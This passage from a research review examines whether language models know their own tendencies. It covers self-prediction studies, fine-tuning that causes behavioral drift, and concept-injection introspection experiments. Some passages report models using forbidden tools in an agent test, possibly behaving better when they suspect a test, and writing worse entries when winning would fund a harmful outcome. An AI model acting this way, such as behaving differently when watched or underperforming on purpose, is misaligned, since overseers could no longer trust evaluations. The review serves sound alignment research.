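Even this may not be self-knowledge. A model given the exact questions might detect that some are unusually easy to argue about, a general fact that the average behavior of a small group of models could miss. Or reading a question may trigger some of the processing the model would use to answer it, much as in self-simulation. In a preliminary test, models predicted how other, named models would do on exam questions. The predictions fit the predicting model's own behavior (+0.28) better than the named model's (+0.21). This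 suggests that models use their own processing whichever model they are asked about. But the test used the data on which the researchers tuned their methods, and a related self-advantage in that data shrank to almost nothing in the final data.

### Where the negative result is weak

Many of the individual correlations are very imprecise. Those for the airline agent rest on only seven situations each, and with so few points, a correlation of +0.24 has a standard 95% interval of about −0.63 to +0.84. Averaging over models and evaluations helps, but the published intervals treat every model-evaluation pair as independent, even though there are only nine evaluations, three of them use the same exam material, and three of the models appear twice. Results on a tenth evaluation could therefore differ more than the intervals suggest.

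The airline tests are among the hardest evaluations to use, even though a large share of their reliable variation is specific to the individual model. The "exact questions" for them include only the start of a long conversation, so a model could know its tendencies and still be unable to foresee how the conversation would go. The measurements are much better for exam accuracy and for choosing wrong answers for points, but only 4% and 10% of the reliable variation is model-specific, so failing to find self-knowledge there is weak evidence that models lack it. Demographic bias combines a large model-specific share with single, simple decisions, and it is one of the two evaluations where a remainder appeared, but five of the twelve entries were too noisy to score on it.

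The results also depend on which models are in the comparison, because they describe how a model differs from those particular models. If the researchers had included a near-copy of each model, the average would have predicted each model better, and less of its behavior would have counted as its own. With a more varied group, more of its behavior would have.

Correlation also can't credit a model for a correct answer that never varies. In the evaluation with forbidden tools, every model said, based on the description, that it would never use one. This was true of GPT-5.5, which used none in any of the test situations. The researchers excluded it from the scoring because its rate was always zero, which left no differences to predict. But the models that did use forbidden tools gave the same answer, so a developer could not have used it to tell them apart from GPT-5.5.

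The models may also have recognized that they were being tested. A conspicuously forbidden tool is an obvious sign of a test, and the controls can't show whether a model behaved better because it noticed. If GPT-5.5 used no forbidden tools only because it suspected a test, its denial would be accurate for the test but not for ordinary use. A model might also correctly predict its behavior in ordinary use and be marked wrong because it acted differently in the test. Apart from these effects, familiarity with public evaluations should have made prediction easier, which makes the poor scores somewhat more convincing.

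None of this is much evidence that untrained models know their own tendencies well. Most of the study's weaknesses mean it could have missed a modest amount of self-knowledge, and the demographic bias result is a reason to look for it.

### When stated preferences predict behavior

Other researchers have found that a model's *stated preferences*, which it expresses when asked, can predict what it does. They compare these with its *revealed preferences*, which they infer from its choices. For example, in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues collect a model's probability estimates along with its decisions, then work out which weighing of the downsides would best explain those decisions.

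The clearest positive result comes from Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute. In *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, they asked five frontier models to compare 72 potential donation recipients in pairs, then ranked the recipients by each model's preferences. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 asked which of two recipients should get it. The ranking implied by each model's advice closely matched its preference ranking, with rank correlations between 0.94 and 0.98. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they ranked low, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.83.

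Preferences had much less effect on how well the models worked. Slama and colleagues had a user promise to donate a prize to a given recipient if the model answered a reading question correctly. Two models were more accurate when they ranked the recipient highly, one was less accurate, and two showed no clear relationship. For one of the first two, accuracy rose only from 88.9% to 89.5% between its least and most preferred recipients. On longer tasks that required tools, preferences made no detectable difference, but the experiment was too small to detect a slight effect.

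Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested more directly whether models put more effort into work that serves outcomes they prefer. They inferred rankings of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries, from the choices of seven models, and these rankings predicted new choices with 94% accuracy. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome the model ranked high or low. Other models judged the entries without seeing the outcome and chose the one written for the preferred outcome 51.2% of the time, no better than chance.

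Entries written after a plain appeal to try hard won 76.8% of comparisons against entries from the same prompt without it, so the models could have done better work. They also wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. Those entries won only 40.5% of comparisons with entries that had no sponsor. So the outcome a model's work would support can affect that work, even though the model's ranking of ordinary outcomes apparently did not. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports a more direct exception, in which models' persistence at a task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money.

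Models' answers to preference questions can also fail to predict their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) used such answers to predict how models would play the last round of several games, when the models no longer had to plan ahead. The predictions differed from actual play most consistently on how much money the model itself would receive.

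Slama and colleagues found near-perfect correlations for donation advice, whereas Blandfort and Pawar found a correlation of only +0.09 between models' behavior and their answers about how often they would put one value ahead of another. These results can both hold because the studies asked models different questions. Slama and colleagues measured preferences by asking which recipient "has the most positive impact on the world", then asked which one the user should donate to. A model with a steady opinion about which recipients do the most good would give the same answer to both questions without knowing anything about its own behavior. Refusals are more informative, since the preference question doesn't mention them.

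Blandfort and Pawar also point out that studies of this kind lack a baseline that doesn't query the model. Such a baseline could matter a great deal here, because models may largely agree about which recipients are worthwhile and which are too controversial to discuss. *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post describing a competition experiment like Zhou and Ackerman's, reports that the preferences it measured were "generally pretty similar across models". Slama and colleagues' five models judged the same 72 recipients, so one could check whether each model's ranking predicts its own advice and refusals better than it predicts those of the other four.

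## Single answers and standing tendencies: what training teaches and what it changes

Untrained models know little about their own tendencies. To test whether training could help, Blandfort and Pawar fine-tuned several models on records of the models' own behavior. The models became much better at predicting single responses, but their knowledge of how they tend to behave barely improved. The training also changed the behavior they were learning to describe.

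### Two questions about the same flattery

Suppose the testers show the essay assistant a love poem labeled as the user's work and ask whether it would praise the poem. This question is about one response to one prompt, so they can check the answer by submitting the poem and reading the reply. They could also ask how many of 100 essays it would praise if they were labeled as the user's, and how many if they were labeled as a stranger's. The correct answers are 70 and 40, and checking them takes hundreds of replies. These questions are about a *disposition*, a standing tendency across many situations, which researchers measure as a rate.

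If pᵢ is the probability that the assistant praises essay i, its rate over n essays is

rate = (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ) / n

An assistant that could predict every response could work out how often it praises essays, if it had the essays and could keep count. Moderately good predictions don't guarantee a good estimate. Suppose it predicts its response correctly for 74 essays in 100. If all 26 errors are praise it didn't predict, it will underestimate its rate of praise by 26 percentage points, but if they split evenly between missed praise and wrongly predicted praise, its estimate will be exactly right. An assistant could also know that it praises 70% of users' essays without knowing which ones.

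### Three kinds of training label

Blandfort and Pawar measured each model's behavior on Anthropic's collection of yes-or-no questions, which covers 151 categories of behavior and doesn't overlap with their nine evaluations. In each category, "yes" affirms the behavior in some questions and "no" affirms it in others. For wealth seeking, a "yes" to "Would you like to be richer?" affirms it, and so does a "no" to "Are you content with little money?" If a model affirms wealth seeking in 80% of the first kind of question and 50% of the second, it has an *acquiescence gap* of 30 percentage points, which suggests that it tends to say "yes" whatever the question. Models' overall rates of agreement are similar, but their gaps barely correlate, so general knowledge of AI models is little help in predicting a particular model's gaps.

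The researchers then built three training sets from each model's measured behavior:

| Training set | What the model sees | What it has to give | Example label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rates | Several questions on one topic | How many of 100 similar questions it would answer "yes" | 83 |
| Deviations | Several questions on one topic | How many more or fewer "yes" answers it would give than a typical model | −17 |
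| Single responses | One prompt | A property of its response, such as the second word | That word |

The deviation labels record only how the model differs from other models. The single-response set has 30,000 examples and follows the method of Binder and colleagues.

Training on single responses produced these changes in four models:

| Model | Accuracy on single responses | Accuracy from always guessing the most common answer | Self-reports of tendencies | Predictions with the exact questions shown |
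|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.8% → 73.6% | 43.2% | +0.18 → +0.19 | +0.45 → +0.50 |
| Qwen3-30B | 34.2% → 70.2% | 42.6% | +0.13 → +0.20 | +0.23 → +0.24 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 52.9% → 64.7% | 38.7% | +0.03 → −0.03 | +0.20 → +0.14 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 62.2% → 71.4% | 38.4% | +0.02 → +0.04 | +0.40 → +0.33 |

The accuracy figures are for categories left out of training. The last two columns give average correlations between the model's self-reported tendencies and its measured rates on evaluations such as sycophancy. Every model became better at predicting single responses, by 9 to 36 percentage points, but the largest gain in correlation was 0.07. A developer therefore can't take a high score on predicting single responses as evidence that a model knows its tendencies.

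The comparison has a weakness, because the tests differed in subject matter as well as in what the model had to predict. The researchers tested single responses on new categories from the same collection, but they tested tendencies on other evaluations with different subjects. A model might have learned something about its rates on the original kind of question and been unable to apply it to exam questions or airline rules. The replication also confirms only the gain in accuracy from the 2024 result. Blandfort and Pawar don't report whether a second model trained on the same records would have done as well.

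### A description that changes its subject

A model's descriptions of itself come from the same weights as its behavior, so training that improves the descriptions can also change the behavior. This is *behavioral drift*. Binder and colleagues noticed a slight shift of this kind. Blandfort and Pawar measured it and pointed out that it creates a moving target, since the labels describe the model as it was before training. They write the process as

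G(M) = finetune(M₀, behavior(M))

M₀ is the original model, and G is the procedure that measures a model's behavior and trains a fresh copy of M₀ on the resulting labels. The first round produces M₁ = G(M₀), which has learned labels that describe M₀. A second round would train a fresh copy of M₀ on labels that describe M₁, producing M₂ = G(M₁). A *fixed point* would be a model M\* for which G(M\*) = M\*, so the labels it had learned would describe its own behavior.

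Suppose the original assistant praises 70% of users' essays. Learning the label "70%" makes it praise only 60%, and learning "60%" makes it praise 58%. If each further round of relabeling and retraining changes the rate by a fifth as much as the one before, the rate will settle at 57.5%, where label and behavior agree. But if learning "70%" makes the assistant praise 60%, and learning "60%" makes it praise 70%, the rounds will alternate forever, even if a label of 65% would have stayed correct after training. Blandfort and Pawar ran one round, so their results don't show whether the process converges. Even if it does, the labels would match only the behavior they cover, and the model could still be wrong about the rest.

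Their results after one round of training on rates are correlations between predicted and measured gaps in 40 held-out categories, where measurement noise would limit a perfect predictor to about 0.98:

| Model | Drift | Original model, predicting itself | Trained model, against the original's behavior | Trained model, against its new behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.269 | +0.463 | +0.736 | +0.934 |
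| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.117 | +0.762 | +0.949 | +0.851 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.051 | +0.761 | +0.942 | +0.949 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 0.042 | −0.173 | +0.713 | +0.719 |

Drift is the size of the change in the model's gap, so 0.269 means about 27 percentage points. All four models predicted their own gaps better after training. Blandfort and Pawar add that Llama, which drifted most, "partly describes the model it used to be". But in their reported numbers, Llama's predictions fit its new behavior (0.934) better than its old behavior (0.736), which suggests the opposite. Their description does fit Qwen, whose predictions match its old behavior (0.949) better than its new behavior (0.851).

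Llama's two figures may have been swapped. The researchers measured the trained Llama's behavior on a sample of only 100 questions, which should have lowered its score against its new behavior, but 0.934 doesn't look like a lowered score. Nothing else they report confirms or rules out a swap.

Either way, the difference between a model's two scores is 0.198 for Llama, 0.098 for Qwen, 0.007 for Gemma and 0.006 for DeepSeek, and the models drifted in the same order, from most to least. So the more a model changes, the more it matters which behavior researchers score it against. The table as printed doesn't show that drift makes models describe their past behavior, since Qwen does and Llama, which drifted more, doesn't. DeepSeek changed least but predicted itself worst, so little drift doesn't make a model accurate either. A drift that raised all of a model's gaps equally would not change the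 correlation.

The researchers don't report a comparison with models fine-tuned on similar questions whose labels were about something else, so it is unclear how much of the drift comes from the models learning about themselves and how much would come from any training on yes-or-no questions. Fine-tuning doesn't disturb every tendency. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes two models that became less aligned on a measure of self-interest after training on subtly harmful medical advice, but not after training on correct advice.

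How much drift matters to a developer depends on which model goes into use. If the developer releases the trained assistant, its reports should match its new behavior. But if the developer uses a low-rank adapter only for the interview and then removes it, the reports should match the original model's behavior, even where the interviewed model now behaves differently.

### Keeping the behavior still

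Developers could also try to prevent the drift. In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer to an exam question would change if a hint were removed from the prompt. The labels came from the original model. In one version, they added a KL-divergence penalty that grows as the model's probabilities for its ordinary answers move away from the original's. Toward the end of training without the penalty, the model gave the same answers as the original both with and without the hint on only about 54% of questions. With the penalty, it did so on about 86%.

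The penalized model's behavior still drifted a little, and its explanations changed to match. When the original model's behavior and its own called for different explanations, it gave the one that fitted its own 79% of the time, although its training included no labels for the new behavior. The figure was 82% in a similar experiment on judging the conduct of people who post on Reddit, and 63% in one on refusing requests. Without the penalty, the model's explanations fitted the original's behavior better than its own. This suggests that a model's self-descriptions can stay current if its behavior changes slowly enough, but Guo and colleagues also found evidence that the rule isn't that simple. Higher learning rates made the model's behavior drift further and also increased its advantage at describing its current behavior. Small low-rank adapters limited the drift but produced no such advantage.

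In a preliminary experiment, *Would this change your answer?* (2026) removed most of the drift by applying a similar penalty to 1% of the training samples. Qwen3-8B's behavior on ordinary prompts stayed essentially unchanged. If behavior doesn't change, labels from the original model remain correct, which avoids the fixed-point problem. A developer could then add this training after settling everything else about the model. However, both experiments taught models to explain single answers, so they don't show whether the penalty would also limit drift when models are trained on rates.

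### Better scores from more typical behavior

A model's self-reports can become more accurate without the model knowing itself any better. Suppose the essay assistant always predicts that it will praise each kind of writing as often as the average assistant does. If fine-tuning makes its behavior more typical, the same predictions will be more accurate.

To allow for this, Blandfort and Pawar checked how well other models' average behavior predicted each model before and after training. This average never consults the model, so if it becomes a better predictor, the model must have become more typical. They subtracted that improvement from the gain in self-reports. On DiscrimEval, their test of demographic bias, the results were:

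| Model and training set | Gain in self-report | Gain in other models' average | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, rates | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma 4 31B, rates | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, rates | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, rates | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |
| Gemma 4 31B, deviations | +0.635 | +0.232 | +0.403 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, deviations | +0.135 | +0.027 | +0.108 |
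| DeepSeek V4 Flash, deviations | −0.143 | −0.101 | −0.042 |

Llama loses more than half of its gain from training on rates and essentially all of its gain from training on single responses. Gemma has the largest remaining gain, and more remains after training on deviations than after training on rates, which is what one would expect if the training had taught Gemma something specific to itself.

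The subtraction is only a rough correction. DeepSeek's remainder of 0.135 comes mostly from its behavior becoming less typical, while its self-reports hardly improved. Gemma's self-reports had no correlation with its behavior before training. If training merely led it to use information it already had about how AI assistants treat different applicants, its score would rise, and the subtraction wouldn't remove that rise because it corrects only for changes in behavior. Asking the trained Gemma about AI agents in general would help rule this out. In their fuller results, the researchers also exclude DiscrimEval for these Llama and Qwen models because the measured behavior was too noisy to score, so Gemma provides the only good evidence of a gain here.

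Guo and colleagues used a stronger control for single answers. They trained a fresh copy of the original Qwen3-8B on the behavior and explanations of their trained model. The copy explained the trained model correctly 78.5% of the time. The trained model explained the original equally well, so its new behavior had not become easier to learn. The trained model explained itself correctly about 88% of the time. Because the copy was nearly identical to the model it was explaining, similarity alone is a less likely reason for the trained model's advantage.

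### How far the gains spread

Training on rates, which taught the models how readily they say "yes", carried over to new categories of the same kind of question but did little for self-reports on the other evaluations. Across the evaluations that the researchers could score, the average correlation rose from +0.03 to +0.07 for Gemma, from +0.06 to +0.08 for Llama and from +0.02 to +0.06 for DeepSeek, and stayed at zero for Qwen. On sycophancy, DeepSeek got better at judging where it would give in to a user (from +0.06 to +0.29), while Gemma (from −0.11 to −0.34) and Llama (from zero to −0.24) got worse.

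Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training at one level of abstraction improves self-prediction only at that level. Most of their results support this. When the trained models saw the exact test questions, three of the four predicted their rates less well than before. Gemma is an exception, and the researchers understate it. They describe its improvement as confined to the evaluation with forbidden tools, where it rose from +0.12 to +0.72, but their figures show gains on all four evaluations, and the average rose from +0.20 to +0.48. One model out of four could improve by chance, and Gemma did not improve in this way after training on single responses.

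### Whether a model represents its own rates

Blandfort and Pawar offer an explanation, which they label as interpretation. When a model responds to a prompt, the activations of that forward pass already contain information about the response. Training works quickly and well because it only has to connect this information to an answer about the response. A rate across many situations, by contrast, depends on what the weights would do in all of them, and no single forward pass represents it. Training therefore has no such information to connect and can only teach the model to associate a topic with a number, which is useless for other topics.

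Some direct evidence supports the part about single responses. Guo and colleagues copied activations from one exam question into another and recorded how this changed the model's answer and its explanation. Across layers and positions in the text, the two effects had a correlation of 0.89 in the penalized model, compared with 0.20 before any explanation training. So the trained explanations seem to draw on the same activations as the answers. But this result is for the answer the model gives with the hint present. The model has to predict the answer it would give without the hint, and for that answer the connection appeared in only one of the two directions in which they copied activations.

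The part about rates is harder to reconcile with the results. After training on rates, the four models predicted their gaps in categories absent from that training, with correlations from 0.72 to 0.95. A memorized list of topics and rates would not cover a missing topic unless it closely resembled one on the list. The models were also given several example questions, so they may have estimated their answers to each and combined them.

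A model might also represent the cause of a rate without representing the rate itself. A thermostat set to 20 degrees keeps no record of how often it turns the heating on, but it always holds that setting. Similarly, if a general inclination to please were active whenever the assistant read an essay labeled as the user's, training could in principle link that inclination to what the model reports about itself, even if the model didn't represent the 70% figure anywhere.

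Blandfort and Pawar propose several tests. One is to show a model all the questions at once, ask for its overall rate, and compare this with the average of its predictions for each question. Both methods use the same information, so if combining many responses is the obstacle, the single estimate should be less accurate. If it were equally accurate, that would be evidence against that part of the explanation. Another test has the model write its answer before predicting, which would show whether it can simulate itself but doesn't do so unprompted.

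They would also test whether models trained to predict rates can predict single responses, and whether models trained to predict single responses can predict rates. They expect almost no transfer in either direction, so clear transfer in one would be evidence against their view. Using the same questions for both tasks would remove the change of subject that complicates their current results.

The most direct test is to fit a *linear probe*, a simple formula that predicts a quantity from a model's activations. If a probe could recover the assistant's rate of praise from its activations while it answered, the information would be present and the assistant would merely be failing to report it. The probe would have to work on topics it was not fitted to and predict how the assistant's rate differs from other models'. Otherwise it might only be detecting the question's topic, which is enough to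 guess how often a typical assistant gives praise.

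## Behavior or internal states as the standard of accuracy

Researchers usually grade a model's self-reports against its measured behavior, but they could instead grade them against a measurement of its internal state. For example, if a probe could estimate the essay assistant's rate of praise from its activations, researchers could train the assistant to report that estimate. Several groups trained models to report internal measurements in 2025 and 2026, and the models learned to report some of them accurately. However, a model can also produce accurate reports without any access to its own internal state.

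### What each kind of label can show

Behavior is easy to check, since anyone who can prompt the model can submit the same essay under two descriptions and compare the replies. A correct prediction shows that the model can predict its own output, but it may have done so using general knowledge of AI assistants. The behavioral label also doesn't record why the model produced the output. The label is "praise" whether the model praises a poem to please the poet or because it judges the poem to be good.

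Internal labels are harder to obtain than behavioral ones, because researchers need the model's weights, a way to measure what happens inside, and usually an interpretation of the measurement, which may be wrong. Their advantage is that a correct report could prove that information about an internal state reached the model's answer, provided that the model couldn't have got the answer any other way. Often it could have. For example, if researchers measure a quantity while a model reads a sad story, the quantity may be easy to guess from the story. And if they alter the model's state themselves, the alteration may directly cause the model to produce the right words.

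### Features and activation patching

For each token it reads, Llama 3.1 8B passes a list of 4,096 numbers from one layer to the next. Researchers treat this list as a vector, h, and look for directions in the space of such vectors that correspond to something recognizable. A direction of this kind, v, is a *feature*, and its strength on a given token is

h · v = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h₄₀₉₆v₄₀₉₆

If the result is high on "Tokyo", "Paris" and "NYC" and low on most other words, a researcher might describe the feature as "city names". Sparse autoencoders find many of these directions automatically, and language models can write the descriptions.

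Such a description shows what a feature responds to, but not whether it affects the model's output. *Activation patching* tests for effects. Suppose a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France". Researchers then run the model on "Rome is the capital of", record its activations at one token and a few layers, and copy them into the Paris run. If the output changes to "Italy", the copied activations were enough to change it. If it stays "France", they were not enough on their own, but they may still matter in combination with others.

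### Training models to explain themselves

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) used measurements like these as training labels. They trained models to describe features, predict how a patch would change an answer, and predict how removing a hint would change an answer to an exam question. The labels for the last task are behavioral, since researchers get them by asking the model the question with and without the hint. Guo, Ruis and colleagues used the same task to study drift.

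In the feature task, the researchers inserted a feature's vector into the prompt in place of a word and asked the model what it represented. They trained several models to describe the features of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested them on features left out of training and on whole activation vectors, a type of input absent from training.

| Model giving the explanation | Agreement with existing descriptions of features | Fit of descriptions of whole activations |
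|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (the model itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 |
| Llama 3 8B | 77.0 | 49.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.3 | 21.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, untrained translation layer | 63.9 | 12.6 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, pre-trained translation layer | 74.1 | 33.8 |
| Copying the description of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 |

Both scores have a maximum of 100. The first is another model's rating of how closely a description matches the existing one. The second measures how well a description predicts where in a text the vector will be active.

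Llama 3.1 8B explained its own features better than Qwen did, and better than a Llama model almost nine times its size. But its predecessor, Llama 3 8B, explained them just as well. A closely related model can apparently match a model's knowledge of its own features, a possibility that comparisons between unrelated models had left open.

The two rows for the 70B model help explain why similarity matters. Its vectors are longer than the 8B model's, so it needs an extra layer to translate between the two formats. Its scores rose sharply when the researchers trained this layer in advance to match the two models' activations. This supports Singh and colleagues' view that a model explains itself well because it already works in its own format. Every explainer also receives the vector directly, so no model has to notice its own state.

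Familiarity with the format reduces the amount of training data a model needs. With only 0.8% of the training data, Llama reached at least 71% of its final score on every measure, while Qwen reached at most 66%. A developer who has to pay for each label would therefore do better to train the model itself, or a closely related one, than an unrelated model.

For the other two tasks, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B to explain Qwen. They counted an answer as correct only if it was right about both whether the output would change and what the output would be.

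| Task | Qwen about itself | Llama about Qwen | Qwen without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of patching | 64.0% | 54.1% | 5.0% |
| Effect of removing a hint | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |

Qwen's advantage over Llama was about 10 points when the label came from an internal intervention and 25 points when it came from behavior, so internal labels don't necessarily reveal more self-specific signal. Because Llama was the only other model in the comparison, the result doesn't show whether a close relative of Qwen would also have matched it here. Without training, Qwen predicted a change for only 8.6% of the questions, although the researchers had chosen them so that removing the hint changed its answer in about half.

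Li and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of a model to explain the original. Fine-tuning may change the copy's behavior, which could make its explanations less accurate about the copy itself.

### Detecting an inserted concept

Researchers can be surer of an internal label if they create the state themselves. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey inserted concepts into the activations of Claude models that had no training for the task. To get a vector for "bread", researchers record a model's activations when it reads about bread and subtract its average activations for other words. They then add the vector, v, to the activations in a later conversation:

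h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the injection. The model learns from the prompt that a researcher can inject "thoughts" and may or may not do so on a given trial. It then has to say whether it detects an injected thought and, if so, what the thought is about.

Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and they almost never claimed to detect an injection when there was none. They reported the injection before writing anything from which they could have inferred it. A model that correctly detects an injection may still invent the rest of its answer. When Lindsey injected a vector for text in capital letters, Opus 4.1 correctly connected it with loudness but also called it "overly intense", which nobody can verify.

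A model's noticing that a concept has been injected is better evidence of self-knowledge than its naming the concept. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* that adding a "bread" vector late in a network will make the model say "bread". The vector does not as directly make the model say "yes, I detect an injected thought".

An injection might still make a model more likely to say "yes" to anything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (Hahami, Sinha and Jain, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B by also asking it unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Injections shifted its answers toward "yes" by almost exactly the same amount on these questions as on the question about injected thoughts (r = 0.999). An appendix presents what seem to be the same figures as proof of real sensitivity, but equal shifts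 instead support a general bias toward "yes". Lindsey had asked Claude similar control questions and found no such increase in "yes" answers.

### "Apple"

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts on two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. At the best layer, Qwen detected the injection in 53.9% of its coherent answers, but it named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time at any layer. Neither model reported an injection in the trials without one, though there were only 30 of these for Qwen and 50 for Llama.

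Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake. Even excluding "apple", Qwen's wrong guesses tended to be more concrete and pleasant than the injected concepts. If the models had known roughly what the injected concept was, their mistakes should have been related to it, such as "cake" for "bread".

In another experiment, Lederman and Mahowald made the model appear to have said the concept's name earlier in the conversation. In Qwen, this increased correct naming by up to 17.7 percentage points but detection by only 11.4. They conclude that models detect that something is unusual and then use other means to work out what it might be. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain their own behavior.

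Detection depends heavily on the question. At one layer and strength where Qwen detected injections well, it also said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands, and 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. Its detection rate was higher than either figure. But at many other layers, it was just as likely to say that a different model had received an injection as to say that it had.

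### Training a model to notice

Instead of asking a yes-or-no question, researchers can show a model ten sentences, inject a concept into one and ask which one it was. A general bias toward "yes" can't help the model answer, and the text is the same wherever the concept is injected. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) found that untrained models could identify the sentence with up to 88% accuracy when the injection was moderately strong and in an early layer. Guessing would give 10%.

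Hahami and colleagues trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on this task. They injected concepts at varying layers and strengths, and the models had to give the number of the affected sentence. On concepts left out of training, average accuracy rose from 9.6% to 60.6% for the smallest model, from 14.4% to 34.7% for the middle one and from 16.8% to 28.3% for the largest. Before training, the two larger models already scored 100% at their best combination of layer and strength, so training mainly extended the range of injections they could locate. Training on random vectors instead of concepts brought the smallest model to only 14.9%.

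The researchers also claim that the ability transferred to a new task, deciding which of two sentences had the stronger injection. The smallest model's average accuracy rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give about the same result (50%). The trained model reached 100% in its best setting, while the untrained model's best was 49.9%. Given its average, the trained model must have scored below 50% in other settings. At most, this shows transfer for some kinds of injection.

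Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to detect an injected concept vector and name the concept. The best, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections of new concepts, up from 7.9% before training, and named 71.2% correctly, with no false alarms. The vector was injected only at the last token of the prompt, so it did not keep pushing the model toward the word as it wrote. Training can apparently enable a model to report the content of an injection, even if untrained models mostly guess.

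However, the models learned only a narrow skill. The researchers computed concept vectors in several other ways and tested whether Gemma 2 9B could detect them. It detected 89% to 96% of vectors that pointed in nearly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% to 9% of those pointing in quite different directions. A model trained like this might miss an alteration made by an unfamiliar method.

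The training also had serious side effects. Gemma's accuracy on school math problems fell from 82.8% to 13.0%, although weakening the adapter by a tenth restored some of the lost accuracy without reducing detection. Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests, up from 1% before training. Detection training also made all five models tested easier to push into a particular wrong answer by altering their activations, even though it was meant to teach them to detect such changes.

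### Answers available from the prompt

Singh and colleagues reexamined the experiments in which models predict labels derived from their own hidden states. In one experiment, Ji-An and colleagues sorted sentences into two groups by a model's activations along a chosen direction, then gave the model labeled examples and had it classify new sentences. The sentences described ordinary acts, some of them unethical, such as telling a crying baby "I hate you". The chosen direction separated ethical from unethical acts, so the model could have classified the sentences by judging their ethics, without consulting its activations.

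To remove this clue, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before computing the direction. The new direction was still a real property of the activations but no longer corresponded to an obvious meaning. Accuracy fell almost to the level of always guessing the more common group.

Ji-An and colleagues had also used directions along which the activations varied most, with no ethical labels involved. For these directions, a simple classifier predicted the groups at least as well as the model did, although it used only the numbers that represent the words before the model processes them.

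The same happened with a test of conflicting beliefs, in which the prompt contradicts a fact the model learned in training, for example by supporting Rome instead of Paris as the capital of France. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues had Llama 3 70B predict how strongly its internal states favored each answer, choosing among three levels. Its predictions were correct 46% of the time for the answer learned in training and 54% for the answer in the prompt. A classifier given only the two names, in this example "France" and "Rome", scored 50% and 55%.

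These results show that a model could do the tasks without access to its internal states, but it may still have that access. The shuffled labels are also a demanding test, because models may have access only to states that they use, just as people can report being hungry but not the combined activity of an arbitrary set of their neurons. Researchers can at most choose labels that an outsider can't guess without the weights. In an unaltered model, the prompt and the weights fully determine the activations, so anyone who has both can compute them.

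Injections avoid this problem because they leave the prompt unchanged. But in experiments like Lindsey's, "someone altered my activations" and "something about this is odd" are true on exactly the same trials. To separate the two claims, Singh and colleagues added trials without an injection, where the prompt instead told the model it was obsessed with a concept. If the model could recognize internal interference, it should not have reported an injection on these trials.

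Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 32B both detected real injections with few false alarms on ordinary trials, but they often mislabeled the obsession prompts as injections. When they could choose between an altered prompt, altered activations and neither, Llama performed near chance and mostly chose altered activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither. The researchers don't conclude that models can't introspect. They think models could probably learn to tell the two kinds of interference apart.

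### Evidence from inside the models

Research on the mechanism of detection answers part of this criticism. Macar and colleagues, including Lindsey, studied Gemma 3 27B and found features, which they call *gates*, that promote the answer "no" by default. An injected concept activates many other features that each provide weak evidence of a change and together suppress the gates. When the researchers reset the gates to their normal levels during an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the suppressed levels into runs without an injection, the model claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time.

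A simple push toward "yes" doesn't explain the results well, because reversing the vector should then push the model toward "no". For about 23% of pairs of easily detected concepts, the model detected the difference between the two vectors whichever one the researchers subtracted from the other.

The ability also depends on how a model was trained to be an assistant. Before that training, Gemma reported an injection about as often when there was none as when there was one. OLMo 3.1 32B, whose developers released versions from each training stage, first showed the ability when it was trained on pairs of better and worse replies.

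Models can also detect more injected concepts than they normally report. Removing the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests raised detection from 10.8% to 63.8%, while false alarms rose from zero to 7.3%. Permanently adding a single trained vector to Gemma's activations raised detection of new concepts by 75 percentage points with no false alarms. Detection still varied with the injection layer in much the same way, so Macar and colleagues think the vector mainly amplifies an ability the model already had.

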